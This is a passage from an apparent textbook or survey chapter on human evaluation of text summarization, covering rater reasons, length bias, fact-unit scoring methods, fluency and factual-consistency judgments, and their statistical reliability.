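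The cause of the drop in agreement is unclear. The raters had months of practice with the old screen and none with the new one, and choosing several summaries in order is harder than choosing one. Practice explains at least some of the drop, since kappa for the last 100 judgments on the new screen was 0.52, though that is still below 0.59. The rest of the gap could come from the harder question, the highlighter, or continuing inexperience. To separate the effect of the screen from that of the question, Gooding and colleagues would have needed to test each question on each screen, with raters equally used to all four conditions.

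## Asking raters for reasons

A win rate shows which system raters prefer, but not why. Researchers can ask raters to explain their choices or infer the reasons afterwards from the choices.

### Four ways to get reasons

The simplest way to collect reasons is to give raters a fixed list, as Ravaut and colleagues did with "more informative", "more fluent or grammatical" and "more factually consistent". Raters answer quickly and researchers can count the answers. But if a rater prefers Summary A of the Harfield article and ticks "more informative", the answer doesn't record that Summary B had its facts right. Researchers also can't tell which reason mattered most if raters may tick several, and they lose the other reasons if raters may tick only one.

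Researchers can instead ask raters separately which summary is more informative, which is more fluent and which is more consistent. The Harfield rater would answer A, tie and B, which records the strengths of the losing summary. This triples the number of questions, though, and the three answers don't show how the rater weighs the qualities against each other, so researchers still need to ask for an overall preference. A rater who already likes Summary A may also favour it on all three questions without checking each one.

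Raters can also explain their choices in their own words, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to put on a list. Someone then has to sort the comments into categories before counting them, and a rater who doesn't mention fluency may have found it fine or may not have thought about it. Few researchers use this method. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019 and found 478 evaluations of a single quality, only 20 of which collected free-text comments.

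With thousands of choices, researchers can look for what the winning summaries have in common. This can uncover influences that raters would not report, such as a preference for long summaries. But long summaries also tend to cover more of the source, so it is hard to tell whether raters preferred the length or the coverage.

### SummaFusion's reasons on XSum

The table combines the three raters' answers when they compared SummaFusion with PEGASUS on fifty XSum articles. The percentages are shares of each system's wins, and they add up to more than 100 because raters could tick several reasons.

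| Preferred system | Wins | More informative | More fluent or grammatical | More factually consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 46 | 20 (43%) | 9 (20%) | 26 (57%) |
| SummaFusion | 73 | 35 (48%) | 25 (34%) | 27 (37%) |

Ravaut and colleagues report that raters ticked consistency as a reason an average of 8.67 times for PEGASUS and 9.00 times for SummaFusion. But PEGASUS had far fewer wins, so raters gave consistency as a reason for 57% of its wins and only 37% of SummaFusion's. A system that wins more often tends to collect more ticks for every reason, so comparing why raters chose each system requires dividing its ticks by its wins.

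The 57% does not establish that PEGASUS is more accurate. Raters said which summary was more consistent in only 53 of the 150 judgments, and those split 26 to 27. They preferred SummaFusion 46 times without ticking consistency as a reason, and PEGASUS's summary might have been more accurate in anywhere from none to all of those cases.

### How unevenly raters use the list

We can work out some of the individual raters' tick counts from the averages and standard deviations that Ravaut and colleagues published. PEGASUS received an average of 3.00 ticks for fluency on XSum, with a standard deviation of 5.20. The three raters' counts must therefore add up to 9 and their squares to 81, which is only possible if one rater gave 9 ticks and the other two gave none. SummaFusion's average of 8.33 and standard deviation of 8.74 are only possible if the raters gave 1, 6 and 18 ticks.

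One rater gave PEGASUS all its fluency ticks, and one rater (perhaps the same person) gave 18 of SummaFusion's 25. The three raters ticked "more informative" much more evenly, giving SummaFusion 9, 13 and 13 ticks. Consistency ticks could be as uneven as fluency ticks. When raters preferred SummaFusion to PEGASUS on SAMSum, one ticked consistency at least 21 times and another at most 3 times.

The number of fluency ticks also depended on which system SummaFusion was compared with. On XSum, SummaFusion received only 7 fluency ticks against SummaReranker, and no rater gave more than 5. SummaReranker's summaries are also PEGASUS candidates, so they should be about as fluent as the PEGASUS summaries in the first comparison. SummaReranker may have avoided clumsy candidates, or the rater who ticked fluency 18 times in the first comparison may have used the box differently in the second.

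On SAMSum, raters preferred SummaReranker's summary 51 times and had to give at least one reason each time, but they ticked only 46 reasons. At least five preferences therefore came without a reason. The list had no "other" box, so raters with a different reason had nothing suitable to tick. Adding one with room for a comment would have let them give their reason.

The reason counts for Reddit TIFU do not fit three raters. For example, three whole numbers that average 5.33 can have a standard deviation of 0.58 or 1.15, but not the published 0.71. All twelve published standard deviations are multiples of 0.71, as they always are for two whole numbers, but many of the averages, including 5.33, are impossible with two raters. Someone may have calculated the averages from three raters and the standard deviations from two. The preference counts for the same dataset do fit three raters, so the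 problem seems limited to the reasons.

### One name, several qualities

Raters may also have ticked different boxes because they understood the labels differently. "More fluent or grammatical" covers two things, since a summary can be grammatical and still read awkwardly. A rater who ticks the box for any clumsy phrase will use it more often than one who ticks it only for grammatical errors.

Researchers don't agree on such labels either. Howcroft and colleagues found 204 names for qualities in the 478 evaluations they reviewed, which they judged to stand for only 71 different qualities. Papers used "fluency" for 15 different things or combinations of things, including grammar, readability and how human the text seemed. "Informativeness" had four meanings. One was whether the content was correct given the input, which is close to what other researchers call factual consistency.

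The papers often didn't explain what the name of a quality meant. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 had no definition and 311 had no record of the question that raters answered. Fifty questions mixed two or more qualities. The exact totals are uncertain because Howcroft and colleagues had trouble agreeing on them. When they tested how consistently they identified the quality behind each evaluation, even the five most consistent of them reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25, which they blame partly on how little the papers reported.

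Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, compare three papers from 2020 that all measured "fluency". In one, raters simply judged "the question fluency". In another, fluent meant grammatically well formed, and in the third, both grammatical and logical. If three systems each scored best on fluency in a different one of these papers, we couldn't tell which was the most fluent. The taxonomy contains 111 standard names with definitions, and sample questions for raters.

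Yang and colleagues found that researchers increasingly ask people to judge summaries on omissions and factual accuracy, and less on fluency and informativeness. Questions about omissions are easier to answer consistently because a rater can point to the missing fact.

### The main reason, or a set order of importance

Some researchers ask raters which quality mattered most. *MentSum* (Sotudeh, Goharian and Young, 2022) compared two summaries of each of 100 Reddit posts about mental health, the poster's own and one by BART, a language model. Raters first scored each summary separately from 1 to 5 for fluency, informativeness and conciseness. They then saw the two side by side, without knowing which was which, and preferred BART's in 59% of cases.

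| Preferred summary | Fluency | Informativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 17% | 64% | 19% |
| Post's author | 8% | 81% | 11% |

Each row shows how often each quality was the main reason for preferring that summary. Informativeness was by far the most common reason for both, yet it was the quality on which the separate scores differed least. BART's summaries averaged 3.65 and the authors' 3.46, a gap of 0.19, compared with gaps of 0.32 for fluency and 0.36 for conciseness. BART's summary was probably much more informative for some posts and much less so for others. These differences would cancel out in the average, but each could still decide a comparison.

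The percentages also depend on the denominator, as they did for SummaFusion. Raters gave informativeness as the reason for a larger share of the authors' wins than of BART's, but BART won more often. As a share of all comparisons, BART won on informativeness about 38% of the time and the authors' system about 33%.

Two of the categories overlapped, since a summary was informative if it gave the most important information and concise if it briefly gave most of the important information. Raters also could not give accuracy as their main reason, and they agreed only weakly on the separate scores, with Cohen's kappa between 0.17 and 0.28. But they noted which important pieces of information each summary captured or missed, which is more useful to a developer than a percentage. In one case, BART's summary listed all three of a user's diagnoses, while the user's own summary mentioned only anxiety.

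Other researchers tell raters in advance what matters most. In *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, Touileb, Mikhailov et al. (2025) asked volunteer colleagues to choose between a human-written and a machine-written summary of a Norwegian news article. They told the raters to put relevance first (whether the summary selects the essential content), then consistency, then fluency. Because the researchers set this order, the study does not show that readers care most about relevance and least about fluency.

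A set order of criteria should stop raters from disagreeing over how to weigh Summary A's wrong month against Summary B's missing details. But the order, like the wording of the question, can decide which summary wins, so researchers should publish it with the results. The order can hardly have affected the outcome of the Norwegian study, where raters preferred the human-written summary in 138 of 146 cases.

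Touileb and colleagues describe the problems that came up but did not count the reasons for these choices. Models copied the opening of an article, stopped mid-sentence, confused Bill and Hillary Clinton, or made up a quotation from a man with a new heart. A fixed list of reasons would have put the last two under the same heading, "less consistent", though a developer might need to fix them differently.

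### Inferring reasons from thousands of choices

The Bradley–Terry–Luce model offers a way to estimate reasons without asking for them. Its best-known use is ranking players from the results of their matches. Each player has a strength *s*, and the model gives the chance that player *i* beats player *j* as

P(*i* beats *j*) = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in 75% of their matches. To find the strengths, a computer starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. In each round, a player's new strength is

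new *sᵢ* = *Wᵢ* / Σⱼ [ *nᵢⱼ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*) ]

where *Wᵢ* is the player's total number of wins and *nᵢⱼ* is the number of matches between *i* and *j*. The sum runs over all opponents, so a win against a strong opponent raises a player's strength more than a win against a weak one. The computer then rescales the strengths to add up to 1, and repeats the process until they stop changing.

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) treated the features of summaries as competitors. The study used 5,000 pairs from OpenAI's large public set of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Simple counting rules measured features such as length, and GPT-4 judged others, such as fluency and whether the summary contained made-up facts. When raters preferred one summary, each feature found only in that summary counted as a win over each feature found only in the other.

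Suppose a rater prefers Summary A of the Harfield article, with the features "long", "covers much of the source" and "one made-up fact", to Summary B, with the features "short", "covers little of the source" and "no made-up facts". The choice counts as nine wins, one for each pairing of a feature from A with a feature from B, including a win for "one made-up fact" over "no made-up facts". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Over thousands of pairs, such misleading wins should partly cancel out, but not if two features nearly always appear together.

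The strongest feature was serving the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice (0.074), followed by being unambiguous (0.059), matching the post's style (0.050) and being fluent (0.043). Having no made-up facts came seventh (0.038), and having more than two came last (0.007). By the formula, "no made-up facts" beats "more than two" 85% of the time but loses to "same purpose" 66% of the time. Raters penalized summaries with many errors but gave little extra credit for having none.

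These strengths do not measure how often a feature decides a choice. Fluency counts only when one summary is fluent and the other is not, so if nearly all the summaries are fluent, it could be a strong feature and still rarely affect a choice.

The strengths also depend on what people are summarizing. For news articles from CNN/DailyMail, raters favoured longer summaries that covered more of the source, and straying from the main topic hardly mattered. GPT-4's labels also contained errors. In a check of 50 summaries, it split 86% correctly into separate facts, and it was right about made-up facts 89% of the time and about whether a fact belonged to the main topic 83% of the time.

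Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, analysed OpenAI's Reddit data with a simpler method. They scored one feature at a time, using only the pairs in which the two summaries differed on it, instead of counting every feature of the winner as beating every feature of the loser. A feature's score is the share of those pairs in which the summary with more of it won, minus the share in which it lost. Serving the same purpose as the post again scored highest, at 0.596, which means that such summaries won about 80% of those pairs. Matching the post's level of formality scored almost the same (0.594). Using many words that were not in the post scored −0.167, so raters slightly disliked it.

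Two different methods ranked the same feature first, so the result probably does not come from the assumption in Hu and colleagues' version of the model. But both teams used OpenAI's Reddit data and GPT-4 models to label whether a summary served the post's purpose. Both analyses would be flawed in the same way if the raters in that data had unusual tastes, or if GPT-4 tends to label summaries as serving the post's purpose when they are good for other reasons.

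## Judging informativeness

When raters preferred SummaFusion, the reason they ticked most often was "more informative", but that phrase can mean several things. Here are three more invented summaries of the Harfield article:

> Summary C: Harfield council voted on Tuesday to repair a bridge after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports last month.
>
> Summary D: Mill Lane bridge will close from 3 March to September.
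>
> Summary E: Harfield council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Lane bridge for repairs from 3 March until September, after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports last month.

Summary C contains more facts than Summary D, but it leaves out the name of the bridge and the dates, which matter most to a driver. A rater could call C more informative because it has more facts, or D because its facts are more important. Summary E covers everything in the other two, so it is more informative in both senses. But E uses 28 words, and D gives a driver the essentials in 10, so a rater who cares about content per word could still choose D.

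Some researchers assess completeness and conciseness separately. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness as the share of the source's key facts that a summary conveys, and conciseness as the share of the summary's sentences that convey a key fact. A summary can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of hospital discharge summaries without knowing which came from a physician and which from GPT-4o, a language model. The physicians' summaries were longer (204 words against 124) and had a median of 5.0 out of 5 for completeness, against 4.5 for the model's. For conciseness, the physicians' median was 4.5 and the model's 5.0. Total scores, which also included correctness, had the same median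 of 14 out of 15. If the researchers had asked only which summary was more informative, the answer could have depended on how each clinician interpreted "informative".

Raters may also judge a summary more informative for extra content that adds little. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that lengthened a model's summaries by adjusting the internal units that track length. Human scores for informativeness rose and scores for conciseness fell slightly, although the paper describes the added material as redundant.

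### Do raters just like longer texts?

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, built a large collection of human ratings called RoSE, and used part of it to test how much raters' scores depend on what they see. Workers on Mechanical Turk scored summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles by 12 systems, from 1 to 5, with three ratings per summary. They did this in three ways:

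- Without the source, raters imagined that each text summarized a longer news article and said how good a summary it was.
- With the source, they scored how well the summary captured all and only the important points.
- With the reference summary, they scored how similar the information in the two summaries was.

| What raters saw | Alpha | Correlation with length | Correlation with scores against the source |
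|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.346 | 0.833 | 0.926 |
| Summaries and source | 0.220 | 0.875 | – |
| Summaries and reference | 0.274 | −0.550 | −0.247 |

Raters who read the article ranked the 12 systems, by average score, in nearly the same order as raters who had not, and both groups favoured systems that wrote longer summaries. The systems' average scores against the article correlated negatively with their average scores against the reference summary, although both should reflect whether a summary has the important content. Raters also agreed more with one another when they had not seen the article, possibly because they shared a preference for certain kinds of text.

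The 0.926 correlation does not prove that raters ignored the article. A system that picks out the main points may also write summaries that look good on their own, and longer summaries usually do cover more. The correlation is also based on twelve averages, which leave out a lot of variation. For single summaries, scores with and without the source correlated at only 0.526.

A smaller check gives better evidence of prior taste. Liu and colleagues studied four raters who had each judged summaries of about 20 articles. A rater's scores with the source correlated at 0.404 with the same rater's scores without it, but at only 0.188 with other raters' scores with the source. A rater's general harshness can't explain the difference, because the correlations compare summaries of the same article. The difference might come from memory if raters recognised summaries they had already scored.

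Researchers can separate a preference for length from a preference for content by changing the length. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. In nearly every pair the lawyers compared, the better document was also longer. In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the better one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs, and their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

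A simple model splits the original preference into two parts. Let *L* be the advantage of being longer, in percentage points, and *Q* the advantage of everything else:

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

The solution is *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length goes with about two-thirds of the better document's original lead of 20.3 points. The researchers warn that this may not all be bias, since the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. But the size of the gap in length hardly mattered in the original comparisons, where the lawyers preferred the better document in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. This would fit a habit of favouring whichever document looks longer.

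### Counting small facts

Liu and colleagues propose a method that spares raters from deciding how informative a summary is. Someone breaks the reference summary into small facts, called Atomic Content Units, and raters say only whether each one is present in a system's summary. It develops the Pyramid method of 2004. The reference for the Harfield article, "Mill Lane bridge will close from March to September because inspectors found cracked supports", could yield four units:

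1. Mill Lane bridge will close.
2. The closure starts in March.
3. The closure lasts until September.
4. Inspectors found cracked supports.

A summary's score is the number of units it contains, *m*, divided by the total, *n*. Because a long summary has more chances to include a unit, a second version of the score penalizes any summary longer than the reference:

penalized score = (*m* / *n*) × exp( min(0, (1 − *s*/*r*) / *α*) )

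*s* and *r* are the word counts of the summary and the reference, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the exponent is 0 and the score stays the same. The table shows the scores of four summaries of the Harfield article with *α* = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used for CNN/DailyMail. Summary A is the earlier one with the wrong month (December).

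| Summary | Words | Units present | Score | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | 28 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The penalty moves D into first place, ahead of E, which ranked first without it. It even puts A, which gives the wrong month, ahead of E, which is accurate and complete. A loses a quarter of the marks for wrongly giving the month as December, the same as if it had given no month, because raters record only whether a fact from the reference is present.

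The ranking also depends on *α*. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues chose a value that removed the correlation between score and length, which was 5 for XSum and 0.5 for SAMSum. Summary E would score 0.82 and rank first with *α* = 5, but would score only 0.14 with *α* = 0.5. This method corrects for length even when a longer summary scores higher because it includes more of the important content.

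On real summaries, the length penalty can remove most of a system's lead. On CNN/DailyMail, GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and contained 44.5% of the units, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and contained 36.4%. After the penalty, their scores were 34.9 and 34.1.

Raters agreed far more when they matched facts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.757) than when they gave open ratings against the source (0.220). The 0.757 covers only the matching, because a single person wrote the units for each reference. Liu and colleagues accept that writing units is partly subjective but point out that every system is judged against the same units. In an early trial, having different people write the units made little difference to agreement on the matching. Despite the higher agreement on matching, open ratings, with or without the source, were more likely to show a significant difference between two systems.

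Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) object in *QAPyramid* that an Atomic Content Unit has no precise definition and that a summary gets no credit for part of one. For example, a summary that says a vaccine took 30 years to develop but doesn't name the developer gets no credit for the unit "British firm developed the vaccine". Their method instead has workers write short questions and answers about each verb in the reference, such as who developed something and what they developed. This produced an average of 17 items per CNN/DailyMail reference, compared with 11 Atomic Content Units, and alpha was about the same (0.74). For 21% of the verbs, a summary contained some of the items but not all, which an all-or-nothing unit can't record.

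Zhang and colleagues also found that some language models get stuck and repeat a sentence over and over, which violates the assumption behind the length penalty that longer summaries contain more facts. Summaries by one small model, Llama-3-8B, averaged 273 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 58 for the references. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for repetition and counted only the non-repeated text as length.

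### Whose idea of importance?

Under both teams' fact-counting methods, a summary scores higher for choosing the same content as one reference. Liu and colleagues give an example from a football report about a collision between Chelsea's Oscar and Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina. The reference yields nine units. A summary by BRIO, a system trained on this kind of news summary, contained seven of them, and one by GPT-3, an early large language model, contained three. Yet raters who had read the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. GPT-3's summary included television pundits' view that the collision deserved a penalty, which earned nothing because the reference left it out.

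Every unit also counts equally. In the football example, "David Ospina is a goalkeeper" counts as much as "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty". The original Pyramid method drew on several reference summaries and gave units different weights, but Liu and colleagues had only one reference per article and did not weight them.

Four systems and the references themselves show how much the choice of method matters:

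| Summaries by | Average words | Score without source (1–5) | Score against source (1–5) | Share of units present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 26.8% |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 29.5% |
| Reference | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

GPT-3's summaries scored highest with raters and contained the fewest units. The fact-counting method measures how closely a system's summaries match the references, which the raters liked least. But the references were also the shortest, and the raters' preference for longer summaries may have lowered the references' scores. Length doesn't fully explain GPT-3's lead, since BART's summaries were just as long.

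Researchers can avoid relying on one reference by drawing the facts from the source. Lee and colleagues had language models propose key facts for each document, and three raters checked whether each fact was important, correct and relevant. Of the 2,673 proposed facts, 2,509 passed. Other raters could then match these facts to any system's summary. Their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.58 across nine kinds of text, ranging from 0.41 for medical papers to 0.80 for how-to articles. Because the raters checked only facts that models had proposed, a summary would get no credit for an important fact the models had missed.

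Even a perfect list of key facts would assume that the same facts matter to everyone. Cachola and colleagues had 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, ask questions from their own work and compare machine-written answers based on research abstracts. Answers that took the reader's stated background into account won 79 of the 125 final comparisons that had a winner. When both answers came from the same model, they won only 51 of 89, a lead that could be due to chance. The researchers chose not to measure agreement between volunteers, because readers with different needs ought to prefer different summaries.

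### Controlling for length

The most direct control is to give every system the same target length, but models often miss it. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a set length, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 7% to 60%. They had a program count the words and send each draft back until it fitted, which worked for all but 4 of 800 summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) instead kept only documents whose human-written summaries had 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for 100 words. This method is simpler, but the remaining documents may not be typical of the dataset.

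A limit on the number of sentences controls length less tightly, because sentences can differ greatly in length. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, tested a system that picks the best sentences from several drafts, up to a fixed number. Twenty students compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which system had written them, and preferred the new system's more often. It helps that the researchers also reported how long the summaries were.

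A study should at least report the length of its summaries. The system in *ThreadSumm* (2026), which summarizes online discussions, wrote 169 words on average, while the other four systems wrote 103 to 117. It led on two automatic scores for factual consistency. When the researchers held every system to between 70 and 78 words, it still led on one score but dropped to fourth of five on the other. Raters had also given the system the best scores for coverage, and those scores should be checked at similar lengths too.

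Researchers can also ask raters to account for length. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters imagined that each summary had a length budget equal to its own length, and said which summary used its budget better. This focuses the comparison on content per word, but raters may find it hard to ignore the extra facts in a longer summary.

If the lengths already differ, researchers can adjust for them afterwards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI study that produced the Reddit preferences discussed earlier, used a logistic regression. In such a model, the log-odds that system A's summary beats system B's are

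*a* − *b* + *c* × ln(length of A / length of B)

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the systems and *c* is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and gives a length-controlled win rate. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons, its summaries are always 30% longer, and *c* is 1. The log-odds for 60% are 0.41, of which length accounts for 0.26. The remaining 0.14 corresponds to a win rate of about 54%.

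Recent studies use similar adjustments outside summarization. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of people's preferences between chat replies, reports results with and without length in the model, so readers can see the effect of the adjustment. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies a similar correction to model judges, using the difference in word count.

The adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of the effect of length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a Google study that adjusted its summary win rates in this way, acknowledges the problem and recommends training systems to write summaries of similar length instead. A panel of three raters and fifty documents provides only 150 judgments from which to estimate *c*. If one system's summaries are always 30% longer, as in the example, the effect of length can't be separated from the quality of the system. The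 adjustment can also take away credit that a system deserves, such as when Summary E beats Summary D because its extra words tell the reader why the bridge was closing.

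## Judging fluency and factual consistency

A rater can judge fluency from the summary alone, but has to check the summary against the source to judge factual consistency. Good systems now rarely differ in fluency but still differ in factual consistency, although raters miss many of the inconsistencies.

### Fluency

Early abstractive systems often repeated words or broke off mid-sentence, so raters could tell a good system from a bad one by fluency alone. For *SEAHORSE* (2023), researchers at Google collected ratings of about 96,000 summaries in six languages. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to six questions about each summary. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to three of the questions. mT5 and PaLM are Google language models.

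| Summaries by | Grammatical | No needless repetition | Everything supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, small, barely trained | 59% | 43% | 27% |
| mT5, small, fully trained | 73% | 57% | 36% |
| mT5, large | 88% | 94% | 55% |
| PaLM, trained on the task | 90% | 98% | 69% |
| People (references) | 91% | 97% | 54% |

Grammar scores separate the two small models from the rest. The models in the last three rows score within three points of one another on grammar but differ by up to 15 points on support from the source. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had raters look for errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. The raters marked fluency errors in only about 1% of the texts, and the researchers dropped the fluency question from their next experiment.

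When nearly every summary passes, agreement corrected for chance tends to be low. Raters for *SEAHORSE* gave the same answer about grammar 89% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.35, the lowest of the six questions. Two raters who each said "yes" at random to nine summaries in ten would agree 82% of the time, so 89% is only a modest improvement. A low alpha for fluency may therefore reflect how few summaries had errors rather than careless rating.

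The *SEAHORSE* raters judged comprehensibility, repetition and grammar before the article appeared on the screen. Judging these first saves time and keeps raters from using the article to make sense of a vague summary, or from marking down the grammar because they found a wrong date.

Researchers can also score fluency automatically, using a language model to measure how predictable each word is. *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (Hyun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared such a score with human judgments. Its system shortens a news sentence to a set length and may use new words, while a rival system by Schumann and colleagues only selects words from the sentence. For ten-word summaries, the rival had the best automatic fluency score of all the systems, 0.914 against 0.886 for the new system.

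Three native speakers of English compared the two systems on 100 summaries, and their judgments disagreed with the automatic score. By majority vote, the new system was more fluent in 32 cases and less fluent in 10, with 58 ties. This evidence is modest because Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was only 0.22. All three raters gave the same verdict in just 27 cases. The new system won 13 of these, lost 5 and tied 9. Against a second rival with a much lower automatic score (0.798), the raters preferred the new system by 69 to 21 and agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.51.

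A summary from the first rival suggests how the score can mislead. The source reported that Shimon Peres, then Israel's prime minister, was confident that a ceasefire in Lebanon would hold, partly because it was in Syria's interest. The summary, "israeli prime minister shimon peres confident in syria", is false even though each word follows naturally from the one before.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

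To find such an error, a rater has to compare the summary with the source one claim at a time. For example, Summary A of the Harfield article reads, "Mill Lane bridge will close from March to December after inspectors found cracks in two supports."

1. Find each claim. Summary A makes at least four: the bridge will close, the closure starts in March, it ends in December, and inspectors found cracks in two supports.
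2. Find the support for each claim. This is quick when the summary copies the source's words. It is slowest when a claim has no support, because the rater has to search the whole source before ruling it out.
3. Decide whether the support is good enough. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, count a claim as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, strongly imply or logically entail it. "The bridge will shut" is a harmless paraphrase. "The bridge will be closed for about six months" is an inference, but it follows from the dates. "Drivers face long delays" is plausible, but nothing in the article supports it.
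4. Decide what to do about outside knowledge. A claim may be true even though the source does not contain it.
5. Combine the verdicts. Under a strict rule, the wrong month makes Summary A inconsistent. If the score is the share of supported claims, Summary A gets 75%.

Step 4 causes the most trouble. The Hythe ferry article mentions a Mr Snow but doesn't give his first name. PEGASUS wrongly called him Jon, but even his correct name, Dan, would have gone beyond the source. Under a source-only rule both names are errors, although only Jon would mislead a reader. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the outside information in the summaries it studied was wrong, so a rule against all outside information did little harm at the time.

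Judging factual consistency matters more with better models. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 11 raters check 660 summaries by ten language models for content the source did not support. Most of the raters specialised in this kind of error. The study used difficult cases, on which automatic detectors disagreed. Raters labelled unsupported content "benign" if it was true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, "unwanted" if it contradicted the source or was made up, and "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was an error.

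Counting benign and questionable content as well as unwanted content changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth of the ten models. With all three kinds counted, the figure was 84%, and it fell to joint seventh. Borderline cases also lowered agreement between raters. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly wrong, but 0.58 when questionable content was a separate category. In the first round, when raters worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, but it rose a lot after they discussed their disagreements.

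Judging summaries only against the source can also favour models over human writers. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written reference summaries with those of five language models. They argue that people more often add outside facts on purpose, to give context, while models more often make them up. On one dataset, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when automatic checkers compared claims only with the source. Their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside knowledge. Researchers should therefore tell raters how to treat true facts that are not in the source, and report that rule with the results.

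### Scales against best-worst scaling

In Tang and colleagues' study of factual consistency, best-worst scaling gave much more reliable system scores than a five-point scale on CNN/DailyMail, but not on XSum. The systems were BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM, and three workers judged each block of five articles with the source on the screen. The table shows the correlation between the four systems' scores from one half of the judgments and their scores from the other half.

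| Format | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point scale | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling, with the size of the gap | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much the summaries varied in quality. The systems' average scores on the five-point scale ranged from 3.86 to 4.02 on CNN/DailyMail and from 2.79 to 3.43 on XSum. Workers also used more similar parts of the scale on XSum, where the ranges of two workers' scores overlapped by 88% on average, compared with 67% on CNN/DailyMail.

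The high correlations on XSum may be weak evidence of how finely each format can distinguish systems. BERTSUM scored 2.79, half a point below the next system, and a correlation across only four systems will be high if both halves of the judgments score the same system far below the others. Best-worst scaling is the safer choice when systems are close, and a rating scale is good enough when they clearly differ.

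Neither ranking summaries nor scoring them shows how many contain an error. The top-ranked of four summaries may still have a wrong date, and a developer cannot tell from a score of 4 which claim to fix.

### Judging small units

Krishna and colleagues split the sentences of long summaries at conjunctions and punctuation into units, mostly single clauses. Raters marked each unit as supported or not, and a summary's score was the share of supported units. The 120 summaries, each about 200 words or more, covered science fiction stories and biomedical articles, and were written by either models or people. The raters were freelancers with relevant experience from Upwork, an online marketplace, and three of them judged every unit.

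The table compares these scores with ratings of whole summaries. Each figure is the standard deviation of raters' scores for the same summary on a 100-point scale, so a lower figure means closer agreement.

| Source | Whole summary | Small units |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, models kept from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

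Some of the improvement may have other causes. The whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study, whose raters used a scale from 1 to 100. Averaging many yes-or-no answers also reduces random errors in a way that a single overall rating cannot. But both methods put the systems in the same order, so the smaller units seem to have made the measurement more precise without changing what it measured.

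Judging a summary unit by unit is slow. Raters took a median of about 41 seconds per unit in one of the experiments, so a 227-word summary would take about a quarter of an hour at roughly ten words per unit. Krishna and colleagues therefore tested having each rater judge only a random half of the units. The order of the summaries stayed close to the one from the full set, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%. On biomedical articles, judging 30% of the units or fewer was less consistent than rating the whole summary.

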